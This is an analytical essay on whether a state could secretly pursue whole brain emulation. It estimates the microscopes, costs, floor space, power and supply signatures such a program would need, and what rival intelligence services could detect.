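# The feasibility of concealing a state whole brain emulation program

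## What an emulation program is and what it would have to hide

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into a computer. Researchers would scan the brain finely enough to record its wiring, add what they know about how its cells behave, and run the result as a program. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for it in 2008. Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain, though neuroscientists have mapped the full wiring of a few small brains.

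*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons for wanting an emulation: scientists could experiment on it at will, clinicians could test treatments quickly, and some researchers hope for AI systems built on the same plan as the human mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats emulation as a second route to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas), one that does not depend on progress in machine learning. A state might well want to hide a route to machine intelligence that its rivals have neglected, though it has little reason to hide a way of testing drugs.

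### Emulation and simulation

A state pursuing a simulation would have far less to hide than one pursuing an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues take the distinction from Sandberg and Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal chain of causes at a chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

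How much detail an emulation needs is an open question. Modeling neurons and their connections may be enough, or a faithful model may also need glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones or individual proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and plasticity, which is the way connections change with experience. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent of the neurons. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons, who led that project, asks for a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulating systems, accurate neural activity, and plasticity. No existing model has all four.

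He also expects the first emulations to be generic, with no one person's memories, because researchers will have to pool data from many individuals. Copying a particular scientist would be harder for a state. But both aims require scanning at least one whole brain at full resolution, so the difference matters little for concealment.

A simulation can reach the scale of a human brain without any such scan. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons), the full human complement, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The wiring was not copied from an actual brain. The team used MRI scans to divide the cortex into 18,432 blocks of nearly 900,000 neurons each, and estimated the links between blocks from diffusion imaging, a form of MRI that traces nerve fibers. Within each block they used a standard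 circuit and drew the strengths and delays of its connections from normal distributions. They left out plasticity. To save memory, their software can regenerate the synapses from a random-number seed when it needs them instead of storing them, which works only because the wiring is random within statistical limits. A measured connectome, the complete map of a brain's neurons and connections, could not be regenerated this way.

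Feng and colleagues say their work is for studying brain disorders, and their test case compares epileptic with normal activity. News that a country has simulated a human brain is therefore weak evidence of an emulation program, though it does show that the country has the computers and programmers for the last stage of one.

### From tissue to a running model

An emulation program has five kinds of work to do. Each leaves signatures, meaning traces that an outsider could observe.

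The structural work starts with a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, remove it and cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometers thick. Cutting destroys the specimen, so a ruined section leaves a permanent gap in the map.

Microscopes then photograph every section. The images have to show the finest branches of neurons, which *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) puts at under 100 nanometers across, and the gaps at synapses, which are about 20 nanometers wide. The voxels, the smallest cubes of tissue in the image, are therefore usually about 10 nanometers on a side. Nearly all existing connectomes come from volume electron microscopy, which uses electron beams to build a three-dimensional image slice by slice. An ordinary light microscope cannot resolve anything much below 200 nanometers, but expansion microscopy overcomes this limit by swelling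 the tissue in a gel, up to twentyfold, before imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues report an effective resolution of about 20 nanometers with this method, enough to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex. It also lets researchers stain particular proteins, whereas electron images are gray and carry little chemical information.

Two other methods are further off. X-ray microscopes could in principle work much faster, but *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* reports only enough contrast in expanded tissue to make out cell bodies. Boxuan Zhao's group at the University of Illinois tags each neuron with an RNA barcode and uses sequencing to find which barcodes meet at a synapse, so it doesn't need to trace images. According to Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* (2026), the group has mapped just over 1,000 neurons in a mouse and hopes eventually to map the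 whole mouse brain. An analyst who watched only for microscopes would miss a program built on sequencing, but at the current scale that is a distant worry.

The next step is segmentation, in which software traces the outline of each neuron through the stack of images. Google's flood-filling networks, for example, start from a single pixel and add the others that belong to the same cell. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or fuses two into one. People then proofread the results to find and correct these errors, which is the most laborious part of the pipeline. Schons estimates that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and branches far more.

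Schons's fly figure agrees with an estimate from an actual project, though the source is weak. RedState's *Scientists Map the Male Fruit Fly Brain* (2026), an article on a partisan American news site, reports that the team behind this year's male fly connectome estimated its proofreading at 44 person-years. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is just under half an hour for each of the 166,700 neurons. The mouse figure may fall fast. By Schons's account, Google's PATHFINDER software, which judges whether a proposed join between two fragments looks like a real neuron, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. The nonprofit E11 Bio marks each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so that software can tell neighbors apart by color. Many experts expect proofreading to be largely automatic before long, which would also reduce the number of people who have to keep the secret.

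Wiring alone does not show how a neuron behaves, so researchers also record living brains. To get activity and wiring from the same animal, a project has to record first and fix the tissue afterwards. After hundreds of trial-and-error attempts, a team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus did this with a zebrafish larva, recording about 70,000 neurons before scanning the same brain. Larger brains are much harder to record. Optical methods reach about a million neurons in a mouse, roughly 1 percent of its brain, and are too slow to catch many individual spikes. In humans, recordings at this resolution come only from clinical settings and cover tiny volumes. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any organism's neurons at once. Schons puts the record for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, at half.

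A human program would therefore have to infer what neurons do from their shape, connections and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved problem, and Schons describes it as speculative and underexplored. Even with enough money and microscopes, a secret program would have to solve this problem itself or wait for open laboratories to publish a solution.

The final stage is building and running the model. Each digital neuron is a formula with anywhere from about a hundred to millions of adjustable parameters, which programmers tune until the model's activity matches the recordings. They can then test the model on recordings they held back, or connect it to a simulated body and compare its movements with those of the real animal. Schons estimates that a human-scale model would need about 20,000 graphics processors even with the simplest neurons, and that moving data between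 processors would slow it more than the arithmetic would.

### Where the field stands in late 2026

The fruit fly is the largest animal with a finished brain map. FlyWire, a consortium based at Princeton, published a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 proofread neurons, in October 2024. On September 3, 2026, the journal *Cell* published a map of a male's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026), who worked on the male map at Google Research, write in *A connectomics milestone* that it came from a decade-long partnership led by Janelia, has about 125 million synaptic connections, and is the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. They write that mapping the human brain is "not yet possible".

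| Brain | Neurons | Wiring mapped at synaptic resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, about ten datasets |
| Fruit fly, adult | 139,255 (female brain); about 166,700 (male brain and nerve cord) | complete for both sexes |
| Zebrafish larva | 70,000 recorded in one animal | whole brain imaged, fully proofread map still to come |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 1 mm³ of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain, a small fraction of neurons proofread |
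| Human | 86 billion | about 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, 0.00007% of the brain, 104 neurons proofread |

The mouse and human rows are based on a September 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, and nothing published since has changed them. *Catena* (2026), a September paper on software for connectomics, still lists only partial volumes for both species. Projects under way aim to map about 10 cubic millimeters of mouse brain. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that the next whole brains the Janelia team plans to map are those of small fish. On November 2, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and noted doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. Training a model to match recorded data does not by itself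 reproduce a brain's wiring, so such a twin would count as a simulation under the definitions above.

Forecasts put human brain emulation decades away. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle, put fly and zebrafish emulations three to eight years off and a human one "likely a few decades away". Schons guesses the late 2040s on optimistic assumptions, with an error of 20 to 50 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes to Sandberg and Bostrom an estimate of about a 50 percent chance by 2064. A government that spent heavily might beat these dates, but Schons doubts that even AI will speed up the work much, because the slow steps involve handling tissue and chemistry limits how fast that can be done. A state that started now would probably need to keep its program secret for well over a decade.

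### Degrees of secrecy, and the people to keep it from

A state that fails to hide an emulation program's existence can still hide its purpose. Hiding its existence is the more ambitious aim, because outsiders must find no building, budget or staff they could connect with brain scanning. To hide only the purpose, the state lets outsiders see the activity but gives them a cover story, which is a false or partial account of the work. A cover story suits emulation because every stage described above is also part of ordinary neuroscience. Even interest from intelligence agencies proves little, since FlyWire openly names IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, among its funders, alongside the National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust.

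A state could also admit to the program and its purpose and hide only its progress. A rival could judge progress in scanning more easily than progress in modeling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that emulation has clearer milestones than machine learning, such as scanning resolution and simulation speed, and a rival that learned how many cubic millimeters a plant had imaged would know roughly how far the scanning had got. But Zanichelli and colleagues say the field lacks standard criteria for judging an emulation, so a rival might be unable to tell a program stuck at fitting its model's parameters from one close to success.

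Other scientists are best placed to notice something odd. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighboring specialties. In a community that small, colleagues notice who has stopped publishing and know what an unusual equipment order implies. They can do little about it themselves, but they talk to others. The public hears of such things mostly through journalists, and its reaction matters chiefly to governments that have to answer for their budgets or for experiments on human brains.

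Rival intelligence services can combine purchase records, satellite images and informants, and they seldom announce what they find. Public ignorance of a program is therefore poor evidence that foreign services do not know about it. Rivals also matter most because they can respond. They could start or speed up their own programs, block equipment sales, apply diplomatic pressure or use sabotage.

A state has concealed its emulation program if no rival able to respond learns of it between the first unusual purchase and a working emulation. Before that purchase, the state has only an intention and research of a kind that many countries do openly. Once the emulation works, the state has what it wanted. A rival that sees the buildings but believes the cover story has not learned of the program, so hiding the program's purpose is enough. If the state hides only its progress, rivals still know the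 program exists, and concealment has failed.

The test is strict, and some governments would accept less, since a rival that discovers the program a year before it is finished may have no time to catch up. The detection lag, meaning the time from the program's start to its discovery, therefore matters too. The lag depends on what counts as discovery. A foreign intelligence service may suspect a program years before it can confirm one, and the public may hear of it later still.

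## How large the program would be

Whether a rival detects an emulation program depends first on the size of its facilities. A program to emulate a human brain would end with a large data center, but for years before that its largest installation would be its microscopes. Their number can be estimated with a short calculation.

### The sizing formula

The calculation needs four quantities:

microscopes = tissue volume ÷ (voxel volume × effective imaging rate × time)

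The number of voxels the program has to record is the tissue volume divided by the volume of one voxel. The number one microscope can record is its imaging rate multiplied by the time available. Microscopists state the rate in hertz, where one hertz is one voxel per second, so a 200 megahertz (MHz) microscope records 200 million voxels per second.

Doubling the scanning time halves the number of machines. The voxel's edge length matters far more, because voxel volume grows with its cube. The formula makes no allowance for ruined sections, repeat images or a second specimen, so a real program would need somewhat more machines.

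### Burst rate and average rate

The rate is the easiest of the four quantities to get wrong, because a microscope's peak speed is many times its average. The fastest electron microscopes used in connectomics have 91 beams, each of which scans its own patch of tissue at about 40 MHz, or 40 million voxels a second. Together the beams reach about 3.6 gigahertz (GHz). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the same machine, running around the clock, averages only 100 to 200 MHz, which is 3 to 6 percent of the peak. They attribute the gap to factors such as downtime and changing samples. The microscope also loses time when it moves to the next field of view.

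Stage movement alone takes a lot of time. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) describes a microscope at Princeton that steers its beam across nine neighboring tiles before the stage moves, eliminating eight of every nine stage movements. By the paper's figures, it should image tissue about ten times as fast as a 2020 design with the same type of camera.

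Finished scans and published plans both fit the lower rates. A 61-beam microscope took 326 days to image the one cubic millimeter of human cortex scanned so far, a rate of about 67 MHz. *Barcoding Brains*, Balwit's article about E11 Bio, gives about 20 scanning electron microscopes for a five-year scan of a mouse brain, with a combined rate of 3.2 GHz, or 160 MHz each. With the burst rate, the formula would instead give under four and a half years for a single microscope to scan the same brain.

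### The mouse program

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimeters, or 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels measuring 10 nanometers on a side. One machine recording an average of 200 million voxels per second would need 79 years to scan it, so a four-year scan would take 20 machines. Zanichelli and colleagues get the same answer from the same calculation.

Elsewhere they are less optimistic. One of the current 10-cubic-millimeter mouse projects, led by the Allen Institute, is to run two 91-beam microscopes for five years, and they estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50. Scaling up in proportion to volume would give 100, so they evidently expect the microscopes in a full program to work faster than those in the pilot. At the rate Collins and colleagues give for the Princeton microscope, the work would take 35 machines four years. A reasonable range is therefore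 20 to 50 microscopes, though 20 would be enough only if everything went well.

### The human program by electron microscopy

A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimeters has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain and contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels at 10 nanometers. Ten years is a natural length for the scan, and *How to obtain a complete human connectome at synaptic resolution* (2026), a preprint posted in April, has the same horizon. Scanning the brain in ten years would take about 19,000 machines at 200 MHz, or 38,000 at 100 MHz. Adult brains range from about 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimeters, which could raise or lower either number by up to a sixth.

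The published figures agree quite well. Collins and colleagues calculate that one Princeton microscope would need 333,333 years to scan a human brain, so a ten-year scan would take about 33,000 microscopes. By their numbers, each microscope records nearly 200 million voxels a second. At that speed, close to 19,000 should be enough for voxels that are 10-nanometer cubes. But the Princeton voxels measure 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 nanometers, a little over half that volume, so there are 1.7 times as many to record, which accounts for the difference.

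Even 33,000 machines is probably too few for this design. That figure is based on each machine imaging 0.3 cubic millimeters a month, but the builders expect four machines, running 65 percent of the time, to image one cubic millimeter in 37 days. At that rate, about 0.2 cubic millimeters a month each, the program would need nearly 49,000 machines. At the speed the 61-beam microscope achieved on human cortex, it would need over 100,000.

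Technicians would also have to cut the brain into sections 40 nanometers thick, which together would cover about 30,000 square meters, roughly four soccer fields. GridTape, a system that collects sections automatically on a tape, can prepare about 0.16 cubic millimeters of tissue a day, so a ten-year program would need some 2,000 instruments to supply the microscopes. A wider blade, which has worked reliably on sections three millimeters across, would reduce that number to about 230.

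Collins and colleagues conclude that mapping a human connectome with electron microscopy is unlikely for a very long time. Zanichelli and colleagues say that imaging even a mouse brain would require several high-throughput microscopes, and that only a handful of facilities in the world have that many.

### The effect of coarser voxels

Because the voxel's edge enters the formula as a cube, a small loss of resolution saves a great many machines. At 200 MHz the numbers are:

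| Voxel edge | Mouse brain, four years | Human brain, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nm | 20 | 19,000 |
| 15 nm | 6 | 5,600 |
| 20 nm | 3 | 2,400 |
| 25 nm | 2 | 1,200 |

How far a program could go down this table depends on what its tracing software can follow. Zanichelli and colleagues say that connectomics researchers usually ask for a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometers. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometers wide, so they would be only two voxels across with 25-nanometer voxels. Collins and colleagues accept cubic voxels of up to 18 nanometers on a side, or voxels of up to 13 × 13 × 46 nanometers, but they describe these figures as best cases because good tracing also depends on contrast, even staining and undamaged tissue.

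E11 Bio's protein barcodes might allow coarser images, because color would distinguish two axons even where the boundary between them is blurred. Collins and colleagues found no measurements of how much coarser the images could be. Laboratories usually read barcodes in several rounds of staining and imaging, however, and each round requires another pass over the whole brain. Eight passes would cancel the gain from imaging at 20 nanometers instead of 10.

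### The human program by light microscopy

The best demonstration of dense tracing with light microscopes is LICONN, a method that Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025. They expanded mouse brain tissue about sixteenfold and imaged it with a standard spinning-disk confocal microscope, covering about 0.001 cubic millimeters in 6.5 hours. They traced the neurons using software built for electron images, with accuracy similar to that of the best electron microscopy.

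At that speed, one microscope would need about 890,000 years to image a human brain, so a ten-year program would need about 89,000 microscopes. The light microscope's effective rate was 17 MHz, less than a tenth of the average for a good electron microscope. Each of its voxels covers about 2.4 times as much tissue as a 10-nanometer cube, so by volume it is about a fifth as fast. The estimate of 89,000 assumes that every microscope repeats its 6.5-hour run continuously, so it leaves out losses like those that cut an electron microscope's rate from 3.6 GHz to 200 MHz.

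Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the slow imaging to the microscope the team used, not to the method. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a thin plane of tissue and photograph all of it at once, are much faster. If imaging became a hundred times faster, the human program would need about 900 microscopes.

Collins and colleagues used the speeds of three existing light-sheet microscopes to calculate how long each would take to image a human brain expanded enough for tracing. The fastest, which dissolves each layer of gel after imaging it to expose the next, would take 11,363 years, so finishing in ten years would require about 1,100 machines. The other two would take 373,000 and 545,000 years, and would require about 37,000 and 55,000 machines to finish in ten.

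Most of this gap comes from how much the tissue has to be expanded. Expanding it 4.5-fold in each direction multiplies its volume by 91, while expanding it 24-fold multiplies its volume by 13,824, and the microscope has to image all of the expanded tissue. The fastest of the three microscopes resolves finer detail than the other two, so it needs only the 4.5-fold expansion. The others need the 24-fold expansion, which would turn a human brain into more than 16 cubic meters of gel.

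The figure of 900 therefore requires slightly more speed than the most favorable of these three designs offers, and no one has built a working pipeline around any of them. The fastest microscope has imaged a mouse's olfactory bulb in ten days, but at twofold expansion, which was too coarse to reconstruct some dendrites and synapses. There is also no proven way to cut a large brain, before or after expansion, without losing tissue at the cuts. The Allen Institute's ExA-SPIM microscope is fast, covering up to 50 cubic centimeters of gel a day, but even after 24-fold expansion its voxels would be about 42 nanometers wide and 104 deep, which Collins and colleagues judge too coarse for a connectome.

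They think a human connectome by this route might be feasible in 25 to 50 years, but consider even that highly uncertain. At LICONN's speed, scanning a mouse brain in four years would take about 93 microscopes, but a single microscope of the fastest design could in principle do it in under five years. If light-sheet imaging of expanded tissue works as hoped, a mouse program would need no more microscopes than an ordinary laboratory has.

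### X-rays from synchrotrons

A synchrotron is a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. X-rays can pass through several millimeters of tissue, so researchers would need to make far fewer cuts, and the imaging usually leaves the sample intact. SYNAPSE, a collaboration that coordinates about ten synchrotrons, mostly in Asia and the Pacific, plans to map a whole human brain this way. It has reached one cubic millimeter a minute, and scanning a human brain at that speed would take a little over two years. Its target for the next phase is 12 cubic millimeters a minute, which would cut the scan to about ten weeks.

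SYNAPSE is that fast because its images are coarse. Its resolution is 300 nanometers, and a cube of that width has 27,000 times the volume of a 10-nanometer voxel. The images show where cells lie and where long nerve fibers run, but not individual synapses, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that the project has no plans to resolve them.

Other groups have used X-rays to image small samples in finer detail. In 2023 Bosch and colleagues resolved single synapses, at better than 40 nanometers, by keeping the tissue very cold and embedding it in a radiation-resistant resin. But finer detail takes a larger dose of X-rays, which damages the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues also say the method is still too slow for whole brains. It would need much better detectors, and existing synchrotrons already get more requests for time than they can meet.

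Expansion might also help here. In a comment on the online forum LessWrong, Collins proposed scanning a human brain in one year by expanding it elevenfold and imaging it at a synchrotron with 27-nanometer voxels. Elevenfold expansion in each dimension multiplies the volume by 1,331, so the scan would take about 250 years even at SYNAPSE's target speed. Finishing in one year would require imaging about 250 times faster or using many X-ray beams in parallel. The voxels would still be coarser than most researchers want, and X-ray images of expanded tissue have so far shown only cell bodies. For now, a state that scanned a human brain at a synchrotron would get a map of its cells and main pathways, which would not be enough to build an emulation.

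### What it would cost

Published estimates for one mouse connectome run from about $100 million to more than $20 billion. The high end comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British research charity Wellcome. According to Schons, it estimated that imaging would cost $200 to $300 million, proofreading would cost $7 to $21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne 2024) gives a breakdown adapted from the same report that includes a further $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images. The total is between $8 billion and $22 billion, nearly all of it for proofreading.

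The low estimates assume that software will take over most of that work. Schons sees a path to a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. Later in the essay, however, he estimates that the first would cost in the low hundreds of millions and later ones in the tens of millions, because the microscopes would already be paid for. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, lists a first mouse connectome among projects costing $100 million or more.

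These low figures should not count as independent confirmations. Schons led the project behind the summary, and his figure of $100 million over five years is also E11 Bio's own target, according to Balwit. Payne, who founded E11 Bio, claims that its method could cut costs at least a hundredfold, but writes that much work remains before it can cover a whole mouse brain. The actual cost may well lie between the two extremes, and it depends on how good proofreading software becomes.

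The cost of imaging is less open to dispute. Collins and colleagues give a price of about $4 million for a 61-beam microscope, so 20 would cost $80 million. Zanichelli and colleagues say that upkeep over three to five years costs about as much as the machine itself. Balwit puts the cost of each vibration-free, temperature-controlled room at $100,000 to $1 million. The total is roughly $160 to $180 million, a little under Wellcome's range. Zanichelli and colleagues also quote running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, which would bring the cost of the mouse program to between $0.7 and $3.5 billion, but they say that hourly costs depend on how much of the time a machine runs. A plant that scanned around the clock would probably pay much less per hour.

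Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, by multiplying the cost of a mouse connectome by a thousand. He estimates that the first human emulation, which would include a connectome, would cost tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s, though he says this could be off by a factor of ten. The two estimates look inconsistent, but the first uses today's prices and the second presumably allows for two decades of falling prices. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts the cost of a human emulation at $10 billion or more and describes a possible coalition of governments, charities and companies on the scale of the Human Genome Project or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

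None of these sums would pay for the human program by multibeam electron microscopy. At $4 million each, 19,000 to 38,000 machines would cost $76 to $152 billion, excluding operating costs. Scaling up Wellcome's imaging costs by volume gives $480 to $720 billion. The Princeton design costs only about $500,000 a machine, so 33,000 to 49,000 of them would cost $17 to $24 billion, and a bulk order might lower the price.

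Light microscopes are even cheaper. Collins and colleagues put the light-sheet models at $104,000 to $300,000 each. Nine hundred of the most expensive would cost $270 million, about what Wellcome estimates it would cost to image a mouse brain with electron microscopes. If the spinning-disk microscopes used for LICONN cost around $100,000 each, 89,000 of them would cost about $9 billion. If the microscopes reach the hoped-for speeds, they would no longer be what makes a human program expensive.

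### The three reference programs

| | Mouse program | Human program by electron microscopy | Human program by light microscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue volume | 500 mm³ | 1,200 cm³ | 1,200 cm³ |
| Voxel size | 10 × 10 × 10 nm | 10 × 10 × 10 nm | 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 nm |
| Voxels in one pass | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 4.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Rate per microscope | 200 MHz | 100 to 200 MHz | 17 MHz, or 1.7 GHz if a hundred times faster |
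| Scanning time | 4 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Microscopes | 20, perhaps up to 50 | 19,000 to 38,000 | 89,000 at 2025 speed, 900 if a hundred times faster |
| Price of the microscopes | about $80 million for 20 | $76 to $152 billion | about $9 billion at 2025 speed, $270 million if a hundred times faster |
| Largest volume imaged this way so far | about 1 mm³ | about 1 mm³ | about 0.001 mm³ |

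## The scanning plant and its suppliers

The number of microscopes determines most of what an outsider could see of a scanning plant, including the size of the building and the orders its owner has to place. The mouse program's 20 to 50 electron microscopes would fit in an existing research building. The human program would need nearly a thousand times as many if it used electron microscopy. If it used light microscopy, its size would depend on whether imaging becomes a hundred times faster.

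### Floor space and electricity

The electron microscope counts are based on the 91-beam MultiSEM, made by the German company ZEISS. In a 2021 brochure for older versions of the machine, ZEISS allows a room of about 4.2 by 4.6 meters, or 19 square meters, for each one. The microscope weighs 1.6 metric tons, and the full installation, which includes a power supply, a rack of twelve computers, a desk and a pump, weighs about 2.4 metric tons.

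Twenty such rooms take up less than 400 square meters and fifty take up just under 1,000, perhaps one floor of a laboratory building. The rooms for the human program would cover 37 to 73 hectares, or fifty to a hundred soccer fields, not counting corridors, offices and the areas for staining and cutting tissue. Engineers could stack the rooms on several floors, but upper floors vibrate more than the ground, and these machines tolerate very little vibration.

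Electricity use is harder to estimate, because ZEISS gives no load for the MultiSEM in the brochure or on its current product page. The nearest figure is in the manual for a different ZEISS electron microscope, the Crossbeam 550, whose specified supply is 208 to 230 volts at 25 amperes, or at most 5.75 kilowatts. The MultiSEM might draw less than this, because machines normally draw less than their supply can deliver. It might also draw more, because it has 91 beams and more computers, and the scan electronics of the newest version, the MultiSEM 706, are water-cooled. So 5.75 kilowatts is a rough figure that could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

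At that load the mouse program's microscopes would draw 115 to 290 kilowatts, about as much as a large supermarket. The human program's microscopes would draw 110 to 220 megawatts before cooling, as much as 90,000 to 180,000 American homes. ZEISS designed the MultiSEM to run around the clock, so the load would hardly change with the time of day or the season, and the utility would know that it had an unusual industrial customer.

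The table below assumes that each light microscope takes up 10 square meters and draws 2 kilowatts, since light microscopes need no vacuum pumps and fit on a laboratory bench. Both figures are guesses, but the two light-microscope columns differ so much that better estimates would not change the conclusion.

| | Mouse program | Human program by electron microscopy | Human program by light microscopy, a hundred times faster | Human program by light microscopy, 2025 speed |
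|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopes | 20 to 50 | 19,000 to 38,000 | 900 | 89,000 |
| Microscope rooms | 400 to 1,000 m² | 370,000 to 730,000 m² | 9,000 m² | 890,000 m² |
| Electricity for the microscopes | 0.1 to 0.3 MW | 110 to 220 MW | about 2 MW | about 180 MW |

### Quiet rooms

An electron microscope gives blurred images if the floor shakes or a stray magnetic field bends the beam. For its Crossbeam microscope, ZEISS limits floor vibration below 30 hertz to 6 micrometers per second and stray magnetic fields to 3 milligauss, less than a hundredth of the Earth's field. Passing trains, elevators and heavy power cables can all exceed those limits. ZEISS also limits noise to 42 decibels in the strictest band, roughly the level of a quiet library. It recommends a separate line from each microscope to the building's main power panel, and requires the vacuum pump's exhaust to be piped outdoors.

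Before a high-resolution microscope ships, its manufacturer requires the room to pass a survey of floor vibration, magnetic fields, noise and temperature stability, according to *Electron Microscope Room Requirements* by Daeil Systems, a company that sells vibration control. The manufacturer therefore knows the address and something about the building before the machine leaves the factory. A rival intelligence service with access to a supplier's survey files would learn more about where a program's microscopes are than it could from photographs.

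A single quiet room is easy to arrange, and ZEISS sells a vibration-damping platform for buildings that fall short. Putting nineteen thousand in one place is harder, because the plant would have to bring in more than 100 megawatts through heavy cables while keeping the cables' magnetic fields away from the microscopes, and it would need ground well away from railways and busy roads. An analyst could infer little about the plant's purpose from its site, though, because chip makers look for the same kind of ground and their equipment is just as sensitive.

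Clean rooms would take up only a fraction of the plant's floor, unlike in a chip factory, where the production area itself is a clean room. ZEISS does not list a clean room among the MultiSEM's components and specifications. It offers plasma cleaners that remove contamination from the chamber and the samples, and an airlock through which an operator can change a sample in five minutes. Dust on a section would still spoil the image, so the rooms where technicians cut and mount tissue would need filtered air.

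### What satellites could show

Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that the most advanced American military satellites can resolve about 6 centimeters per pixel, which is sharp enough to count cooling units on a roof and cars in a parking lot. Such images would not reveal the mouse program, because its microscopes could stand in the basement of a university hospital, where the only change outside would be an extra cooling unit.

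A program to scan a human brain by electron microscopy would be too conspicuous to hide. Equipping the plant in three years would mean delivering 17 to 35 microscopes every day, including weekends. The site would also need a large substation and a large cooling plant. ZEISS expects an operator to spend up to an hour a day aligning and calibrating each machine. At an hour each, the microscopes would require 2,400 to 4,800 eight-hour shifts a day, along with buses or parking for the workers.

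An analyst could use thermal images to tell that the scanning plant was running and to estimate its power. Nearly all the electricity that a microscope draws ends up as heat, about 300 watts for each square meter of its room, or a third of the strength of midday sunshine. The cooling system would release this heat outdoors day and night at a steady rate. The analyst could not identify the machines from the heat, because a chip factory or a data center of the same power would look much the same from above.

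Zanichelli and colleagues compare the size of a plant for scanning a human brain to that of a modern semiconductor factory. The scanning plant would also use silicon wafers. After a robot has cut the tissue and collected the sections on tape, technicians mount the tape on the wafers. ZEISS's sample holder takes an area of 10 by 10 centimeters. The sections from a human brain would cover 30,000 square meters and need at least three million wafers of that size, or about 800 a day for ten years. Regular deliveries of silicon wafers would therefore be consistent with a claim that the plant makes chips.

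An analyst could still test a claim that the plant is a chip factory. Chip factories use very large quantities of purified water and special gases, and need storage tanks and treatment works to handle them. A microscope hall needs little of either. A chip factory also buys lithography machines, and very few companies can make the advanced ones. Its chips eventually turn up somewhere. A plant with the power and floor area of a chip factory but neither its water supply nor its products would attract attention, though analysts would probably first suspect a weapons program or a computing center. Satellite images can reveal that a program to emulate a human brain using electron microscopy is hiding something, but analysts would need evidence from purchases and people to identify what it is.

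A hospital or a pharmaceutical company would be a good explanation for the 900-microscope plant, because 9,000 square meters and two megawatts are ordinary figures for a medium-sized hospital. It would not explain the larger plant, because neither runs a single hall that draws 100 megawatts.

The state could divide the electron microscopes among many sites. At 50 to a site, 19,000 machines would fill 380 buildings, none of which would stand out from above. But each would need its own survey, deliveries, cutting rooms, technicians and managers, so the program would replace one very conspicuous building with hundreds of places where someone could reveal the secret. Wellcome expects that probably only a handful of centers worldwide would image even a mouse brain, while groups in many places could share the later software work. That forecast is about efficiency in open science, but the same efficiencies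 would favor a few large sites for a secret program.

A plant that used X-rays could not be hidden. A suitable synchrotron is a ring hundreds of meters around, and most of those in use serve outside scientists who know what each experimental station does. The SYNAPSE collaboration has publicized its station at the Taiwan Photon Source, which is devoted entirely to mapping brains.

### Osmium, knives and waste

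Untreated brain tissue gives almost no contrast under an electron beam, so technicians stain it with heavy metals, chiefly osmium tetroxide, which binds to the fats in cell membranes and makes the membranes stand out. Osmium may seem ideal to monitor because its market is so small. *Osmium*, from the International Platinum Group Metals Association, describes a review paper that puts world demand at about 1.5 metric tons a year. Most osmium is a by-product of platinum, palladium and nickel production, and South Africa provides most of the primary supply. *Unlocking the King of Density*, from the Chinese metals news service SMM, puts world production at about one ton and Chinese production at under 100 kilograms. It credits the world figure to the same association, so the two sources are not independent.

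Staining one human brain would take about 2.4 kilograms of osmium tetroxide if technicians soaked the tissue twice in a 2 percent solution, a common laboratory strength, and used fifty times the tissue's volume each time. A brain of 1.2 liters would then need 120 liters of solution. Three quarters of the compound's weight, or 1.8 kilograms, is osmium. A mouse brain would take less than a gram of the compound.

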